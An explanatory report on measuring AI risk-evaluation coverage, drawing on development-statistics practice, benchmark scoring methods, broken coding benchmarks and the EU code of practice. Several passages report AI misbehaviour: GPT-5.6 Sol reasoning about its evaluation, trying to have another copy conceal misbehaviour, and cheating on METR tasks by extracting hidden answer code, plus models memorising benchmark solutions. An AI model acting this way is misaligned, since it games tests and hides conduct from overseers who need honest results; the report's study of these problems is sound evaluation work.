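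Setting missing scores to zero is a harsh test, since the lack of a cybersecurity score doesn't mean that a country has the worst cybersecurity in the world. The auditors could have learned more by trying the lowest and highest values among the country's peers. The published rank ranges leave out the uncertainty from missing data. Palestine is ranked 98th, with a range from 97th to 108th, but the calculations behind that range vary only the scaling and the weights, and all use the same imputed figures.

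Adeleke and colleagues are more careful than most about comparisons over time. Because they changed their method substantially after the 2024 edition, they compare only matching evidence, not overall scores. For example, they compare whether a country had a policy on children's rights in both editions.

### One grade for a model

A producer can avoid blanks by running every test on every model. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, works this way. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation, and automated judges decide whether each reply breaks the rules. MLCommons then compares the share of bad replies with that of a reference system built from openly available models:

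| Grade | Share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

Chatbots with different grades have at least faced the same kinds of prompts, and an untested chatbot gets no grade. But the overall grade pools replies from every category, so good results in some categories can offset bad results in another. Suppose each of the 12 categories has 1,000 prompts and the reference system gives bad replies to 2 per cent of them, or 240 in total. A chatbot that gives 110 bad replies, all about self-harm, has fewer than half as many, so its overall grade is "very good". On self-harm alone its grade is "poor", because it gives more than five times as many bad replies as the reference system. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately,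 and a buyer should read those grades first.

The 12 hazards cover only what a chatbot writes in reply to a user, so the grade does not measure whether an AI agent would evade human oversight.

### Estimating ability from an incomplete table

Running every test on every model is expensive, and old models and old tests disappear, so researchers who want to compare many models over several years will have a mostly empty table of results. In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues described a method for handling this that doesn't assign any value to the missing results. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

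The method assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores in the table, ignoring the empty cells. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers have to set the scale's zero, as well as its unit. Psychologists have long used similar methods to compare people who sat different exams.

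Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. Other models have taken both tests, and their results put the difficulty of the easy one at 0 and of the hard one at 3:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Average, blanks as zero | Average of available scores | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | – | 44% | 88% | 2 |
| Model Y | – | 50% | 25% | 50% | 3 |

Both averages put X ahead, because it took the easier test. The fitted model puts Y ahead and predicts that Y would score 95 per cent on the easy test and X would score 27 per cent on the hard one. This uses the evidence much better, but it depends on the models that took both tests. If no models linked the two tests, either directly or through a chain of other tests, nobody could tell which was harder.

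The method accounts for weaker models having taken easier tests, but it will still overestimate a model's ability if the developer publishes only the benchmarks on which the model did unusually well.

The formula also requires benchmark scores to rise and fall together. Models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming and science questions too, so a score on one helps predict the others. Suppose instead that the easy test measured whether a model refuses to help criminals, and the hard one whether it ignores hidden instructions in a web page. If these were unrelated, X's 88 per cent on the easy test would be no help in predicting its score on the hard one. The formula would still produce a prediction of 27 per cent, and a reader could not tell from the number that it was worthless.

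### Whether risks rise and fall together

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on many of the benchmarks, including tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, correlated closely with capability. The researchers warned that a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Some benchmarks, such as those for social bias, had little connection with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

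This pattern is a problem for a single safety score. If most of the benchmarks track capability, so will the score. If the list also includes bias and weapons knowledge, a single number can't represent the results, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

The models in that study are now old, and there is little later evidence. When Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four agent benchmarks, the rankings were on average no more alike than unrelated rankings would be, so on these figures a model's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. If the AgentDojo scores were in fact reversed, the average correlation between pairs of rankings would be about 0.47, but one ranking would still account for only about a fifth of the variation in another. Twelve models and four tests are too few to be conclusive, but these results don't support filling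 blanks in one risk category with results from another.

Scores in different domains can also move together for reasons other than safety. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, while Mistral has five Fs and a D-. This pattern may arise because careful companies are careful about everything. But the grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a statistical model fitted to them might produce a "safety" score that measures openness instead.

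The method is probably safest for dangerous capabilities, when each kind is considered separately. Several tests of hacking skill plausibly measure much the same ability, and a model that solves the hard ones will usually solve the easy ones. Whether a model refuses harmful requests, treats people fairly or accepts human oversight depends more on how its developer trained it, and developers can work on one of these and neglect the others. For those risks, evaluators can fill in a missing result only by running the test.

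## Writing a report on AI evaluation coverage

A producer who wants to report which AI risks have been evaluated can adopt most of the SDG framework's record-keeping. Its method for judging progress from data is much less useful, because there are no agreed targets or deadlines for AI developers.

### What to copy from development statistics

The most useful feature of SDG reporting to copy is its fixed public list of 169 targets. Lists of AI risks change more easily. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. This was sensible, since other assessments deal with the broader concerns, but a coverage rate based on the report's list could have changed between editions even if nobody had run a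 new test. A producer who changes the list should publish that year's coverage on both the old list and the new one.

AI tests also need readiness classes, like the SDG tiers. Four would be enough:

- Ready: the test has a published method, and its results still separate better models from worse ones.
- In development: a method exists, but few evaluators have used it.
- No accepted test.
- Retired: the test once worked, but models have outgrown it or seen the answers.

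The SDG tiers have no "retired" class. A tier list for AI evaluations needs one because tests that are no longer informative still produce scores that look like data. The IAEG-SDGs first reviewed its tiers once a year and later moved to rolling reviews. An AI list should use rolling reviews from the start.

Each category should have a named body that decides what counts as a test, checks the results and retires tests that no longer work. This could be a government institute for one risk and a non-profit for another, but it should not be a developer. The closest equivalent in Europe is a taskforce set up by the companies that signed the EU's code of practice, to help them apply it consistently. The EU's AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission. The taskforce would need outside members before anyone could trust it to assess the companies that founded it.

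The report should label empty cells "insufficient data" so that nobody mistakes them for good results. It should use a separate label for cells where the risk doesn't apply, such as fake photographs from a model that produces only text.

Finally, when a method changes, the producer should recalculate the old results. This is harder for AI evaluations than for poverty statistics, because developers withdraw old models and nobody can test them again. The producer therefore has to store each model's result on every task, and preferably its full answers. If a tenth of the tasks later turn out to be faulty, she can remove them and rescore every model tested since the series began.

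### Where the comparison breaks down

The SDGs have targets and a deadline, so "on track" has a meaning. An AI report can only show whether a model stays within some threshold, and developers usually set that threshold themselves. The text of the EU code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also has companies define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Two companies could therefore both pass even if one set itself a much easier test. A report that counts passes across companies needs a common threshold. If there isn't one, it should give the results without a verdict.

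Models also change much faster than countries. In November 2025, the OpenAI model in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) was GPT-5, but by June 2026 evaluators were testing GPT-5.6 Sol. A country's 2023 maternal mortality figure is still informative about it in 2026, but a test of GPT-5 is weak evidence about a successor with different training and new abilities.

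Developers hold much of the evidence and control access to the rest. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If governments had the same power over WHO's estimates, they could block publication of their own countries' maternal mortality figures.

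The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may react to being tested. Governments can distort their statistics, but counting deaths in childbirth doesn't itself prevent them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this partly reassuring, since such visible misbehaviour suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, and it makes a clean scorecard hard to interpret, since the model could be either safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks that telling which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test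 doesn't provide.

### How quickly AI tests wear out

An SDG indicator can last fifteen years. Two of the best-known tests of programming ability lasted much less.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems to remove the faulty ones. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

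OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found at least 59.4 per cent of them faulty. That is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description. If all 82 problems were impossible, a model could legitimately score at most about 84 per cent. The best model had already scored 80.9 per cent, which would put it about three points below the maximum rather than 19.

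Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* promised "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities". OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than eight months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of those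 to be broken, and a review by software engineers found 249. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number may be higher.

The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which means the best model passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 are broken, as the agents counted, it must have passed at least 56.

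Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests don't check the whole request. But the engineers gave that as the most common fault in only about 69 tasks, so it probably doesn't explain all 105. Models may also have guessed the unstated requirements or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

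METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even a careful evaluator can end up without a usable number. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50 per cent time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

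| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Those data are missing because the model cheated, so the exclusion isn't neutral and an analyst can't treat the gaps as random. In the middle row of the table, the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. The ratio was less than five in METR's interval for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

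The best way to treat cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who needs honest work should count it as failure. A security officer may care more that the model can find hidden files, and for her purposes the usual rule could understate the danger. METR regards none of the three figures as robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. That conclusion is reasonable, but a coverage report should label it as expert judgement.

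### An invented example with 100 cells

Suppose a producer lists 20 categories of risk and 5 models, which makes 100 cells. Somebody has published a result for 60 of them. An independent evaluator has published a result for 30, and in 12 of those the result is for the version now on sale. The producer has set a threshold for each category, and the models meet it in 45 of the 60 cells with a result.

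She could truthfully publish any of these:

- 75 per cent of evaluated cells meet the threshold (45 / 60).
- 45 per cent of all cells have a result that meets the threshold (45 / 100).
- Between 45 and 85 per cent of all cells would meet it if somebody tested them all, since the 40 empty cells could all fail or all pass.

The range is the most honest of the three about missing data, but it still treats all 60 results as correct. Suppose that models meet the threshold in 20 of the 30 independent cells and in 8 of the 12 current ones. The range then widens as the reader becomes stricter about evidence:

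| Results the reader accepts | Cells with a result | Cells that meet the threshold | Share of evaluated cells | Range for all 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45 to 85% |
| Independent | 30 | 20 | 67% | 20 to 90% |
| Independent, current version | 12 | 8 | 67% | 8 to 96% |

A reader who accepts only independent tests of current models therefore learns almost nothing about the full list, but a press release could still open with the 75 per cent figure.

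Now suppose that one of the 20 categories is evading human oversight, and that nobody has published a result on it for any of the five models. The 75 per cent figure leaves out these five cells. The 45 per cent figure includes them among the 55 cells without a passing result, just as it would include five gaps in a minor category. They account for 5 of the 40 percentage points between the ends of the range, but the range doesn't show which cells are missing.

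The producer could delete the category and hardly anyone would notice. With 95 cells left, the percentage based on evaluated cells would stay at 75, the percentage based on all cells would rise from 45 to 47, and the range would become 47 to 84 per cent. Bad results would barely change the figures either. If somebody tested all five models and found that every one could evade oversight, the percentage based on evaluated cells would fall only to 69 (45 / 65), the percentage based on all cells would stay at 45, and the range would be 45 to 80 per cent.

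Weighting the categories by severity would help a little, but someone would have to decide how many minor categories equal the loss of human oversight. Keeping severe categories out of the average is simpler.

### A format for the report

The centre of the report should be the full matrix, with a grade in each cell for the quality of the evidence:

| Grade | What somebody has published |
|---|---|
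| A | An independent test of the current version, with its method and uncertainty |
| B | An independent test of an older version, or one whose method outsiders can't check |
| C | The developer's own test, with a result and a described method |
| Withheld | No result, but a named outside body confirms that it has seen one |
| Insufficient data | No usable result, including vague statements such as "we test for this" |
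| Not applicable | A reason why the model can't pose this risk |

If all the independent results in the invented example have published methods and the developers describe theirs, the 60 cells consist of 12 at grade A, 18 at B and 30 at C. A grade describes only the evidence. An A can belong to a dangerous model and a C to a safe one, so the result needs its own column. Each entry should also give the version, the date and the evaluator's name. Two categories might look like this, again with invented entries:

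| Category | Model | Result | Grade | Version and date | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | P | Meets threshold | B | 4.0, November 2025 | A government institute |
| Help with biological weapons | Q | Not published | Withheld | 7.2, May 2026 | A company, seen by the regulator |
| Evading human oversight | P | None | Insufficient data | – | – |
| Evading human oversight | Q | None | Insufficient data | – | – |

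When a developer releases a new version of a model, the old version's A grades should become Bs. If all five developers in the example released new models the day after publication, 60 cells would still have a result, but the number graded A would drop from 12 to 0. SDG coverage rarely falls this way. A coverage rate that falls when new models come out is much more useful to someone choosing a model today.

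The opening page should list each severe category, with the evidence for each model. The producer should choose the categories before seeing any results. The EU code has a reasonable starting list of four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Coverage by grade should come next, followed by the results.

The summary of the invented example might read: "Nobody has published a test of whether any of these five models can evade human oversight. Of 100 cells, 60 have a result and 12 have a current, independent one. Models met the threshold in 45 of the 60." If a journalist quotes only the last sentence, readers will still see that the 45 is out of 60.

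The notes should give each test's readiness class and what the test leaves out, as Yu and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. The notes should also record any sign that the model recognised the test, and the result under each plausible scoring rule. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does most of this for one risk and one model.

### What the EU code and system cards provide

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply by following the code or by other means. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers.

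A company that signs up must send the AI Office a report on each model that the chapter covers before or soon after putting it on the market. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter shows that the AI Office will see much more than the public:

| | Report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All that help in understanding the model's large-scale risks | A high-level description |
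| Method | How the company ran and scored each test | Not specified |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples from each relevant test | Not specified |
| Outside evaluators | Any available reports, or the reason for having none | Not specified |
| Changes | Version number, date and explanation | A summary of the update |

The company has to publish the summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. So the AI Office could fill in much of the matrix for the four severe risks, but an outside reader might not be able to. The easiest improvement would be for the AI Office to publish the grades, dates and evaluators for all companies in one table, and attackers would not learn how to misuse a model from it.

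The code is also stricter than current practice about outside evaluators. An independent evaluator must not depend on the company financially or managerially, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Companies must also give some outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. If those evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is much better than a permanent right to block publication, though the limit on delays doesn't cover tests before release.

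Companies can avoid external evaluation before release if they show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption is a form of imputation, because it fills a gap with a similar model's result. This will often be sensible, but the matrix should mark such cells as borrowed, since several models could otherwise appear to have been tested when only one was.

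A company must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months if the model has changed. If it deliberately makes a change that creates new risks, it must update the report before release. A six-month interval is short by the standards of official statistics but may be too long for some AI tests.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests at release and can include useful details about method. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which looks at how hard companies try to bring out a model's full abilities, mentions some weapons tests reported as "pass@5", meaning that a model succeeds if any of five attempts works. A model that succeeds on a fifth of single attempts would score 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent, if its attempts were independent. A reader who compared that with another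 developer's single-attempt score of 20 per cent would see a large difference between two equally capable models.

Even a careful system card is a poor substitute for a coverage report, because the developer chooses the categories and readers can't easily see which ones are missing. The easiest reform would be for every card to use the same public list of categories and mark the untested ones "not tested". None of the release reports in Reuel and colleagues' study did this.

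### Objections to the format

The obvious objection is cost. If five developers each released two new models a year, keeping all 100 cells at grade A would take 200 independent evaluations a year. Governments and agencies expected new money to measure the SDGs and mostly didn't get it, and there is little reason to expect more funding for AI evaluations. But the matrix doesn't have to be full. Testing only the four severe categories would take 40 evaluations a year, and the other cells could openly show older results or gaps. Compiling the matrix would cost little compared with running the tests.

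A critic could also say that 100 cells make the results look more precise than they are. "Meets threshold" looks equally firm whether the study behind it is excellent or mediocre, and the METR example shows how much a single scoring rule can hide. The grades only partly help, so the producer can also print uncertainty intervals and withhold a verdict when reasonable scoring rules disagree. A cell with a 40-hour threshold would then have no verdict for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's estimates fall on both sides of 40 hours. Some readers will still count the cells and calculate a percentage, but it is better that they do so from a table that shows the gaps.

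Publishers that imitate other reports worry too little about the incentive to fill cells with little effort. IAEG-SDGs found that pressure to produce SDG data often put volume and compliance ahead of quality, and AI developers would face the same temptation. A company could run 50 easy prompts to change its grade from "insufficient data" to a C.

A minimum sample size would stop the worst of this. If a model's true failure rate is *f*, its chance of passing *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Fifty attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent. By the same standard, a developer would need about 370 to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. Developers could still choose 370 easy prompts, so the body responsible for the category has to approve the test as well as the number of attempts. Even then, a grade that people care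 about will attract some gaming, and the producer should expect to revise the rules.

The most serious objection is that a detailed report could help attackers, for example by showing them which model to use and which questions to ask about biological weapons. Developers are right to withhold the tasks, the answers and sometimes the scores, but they have much less reason to conceal that a test took place, when it happened, which version of the model it covered and who ran it.

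The "withheld" grade lets a developer disclose that much. A withheld cell should count as tested in a separate total but never as meeting the threshold, because readers haven't seen the result. The outside body that confirms the test should have read the full results and be free to say if it finds them inadequate. A company could still claim that publishing a score is dangerous when the score is only embarrassing, so the same body should decide whether the secrecy is justified.
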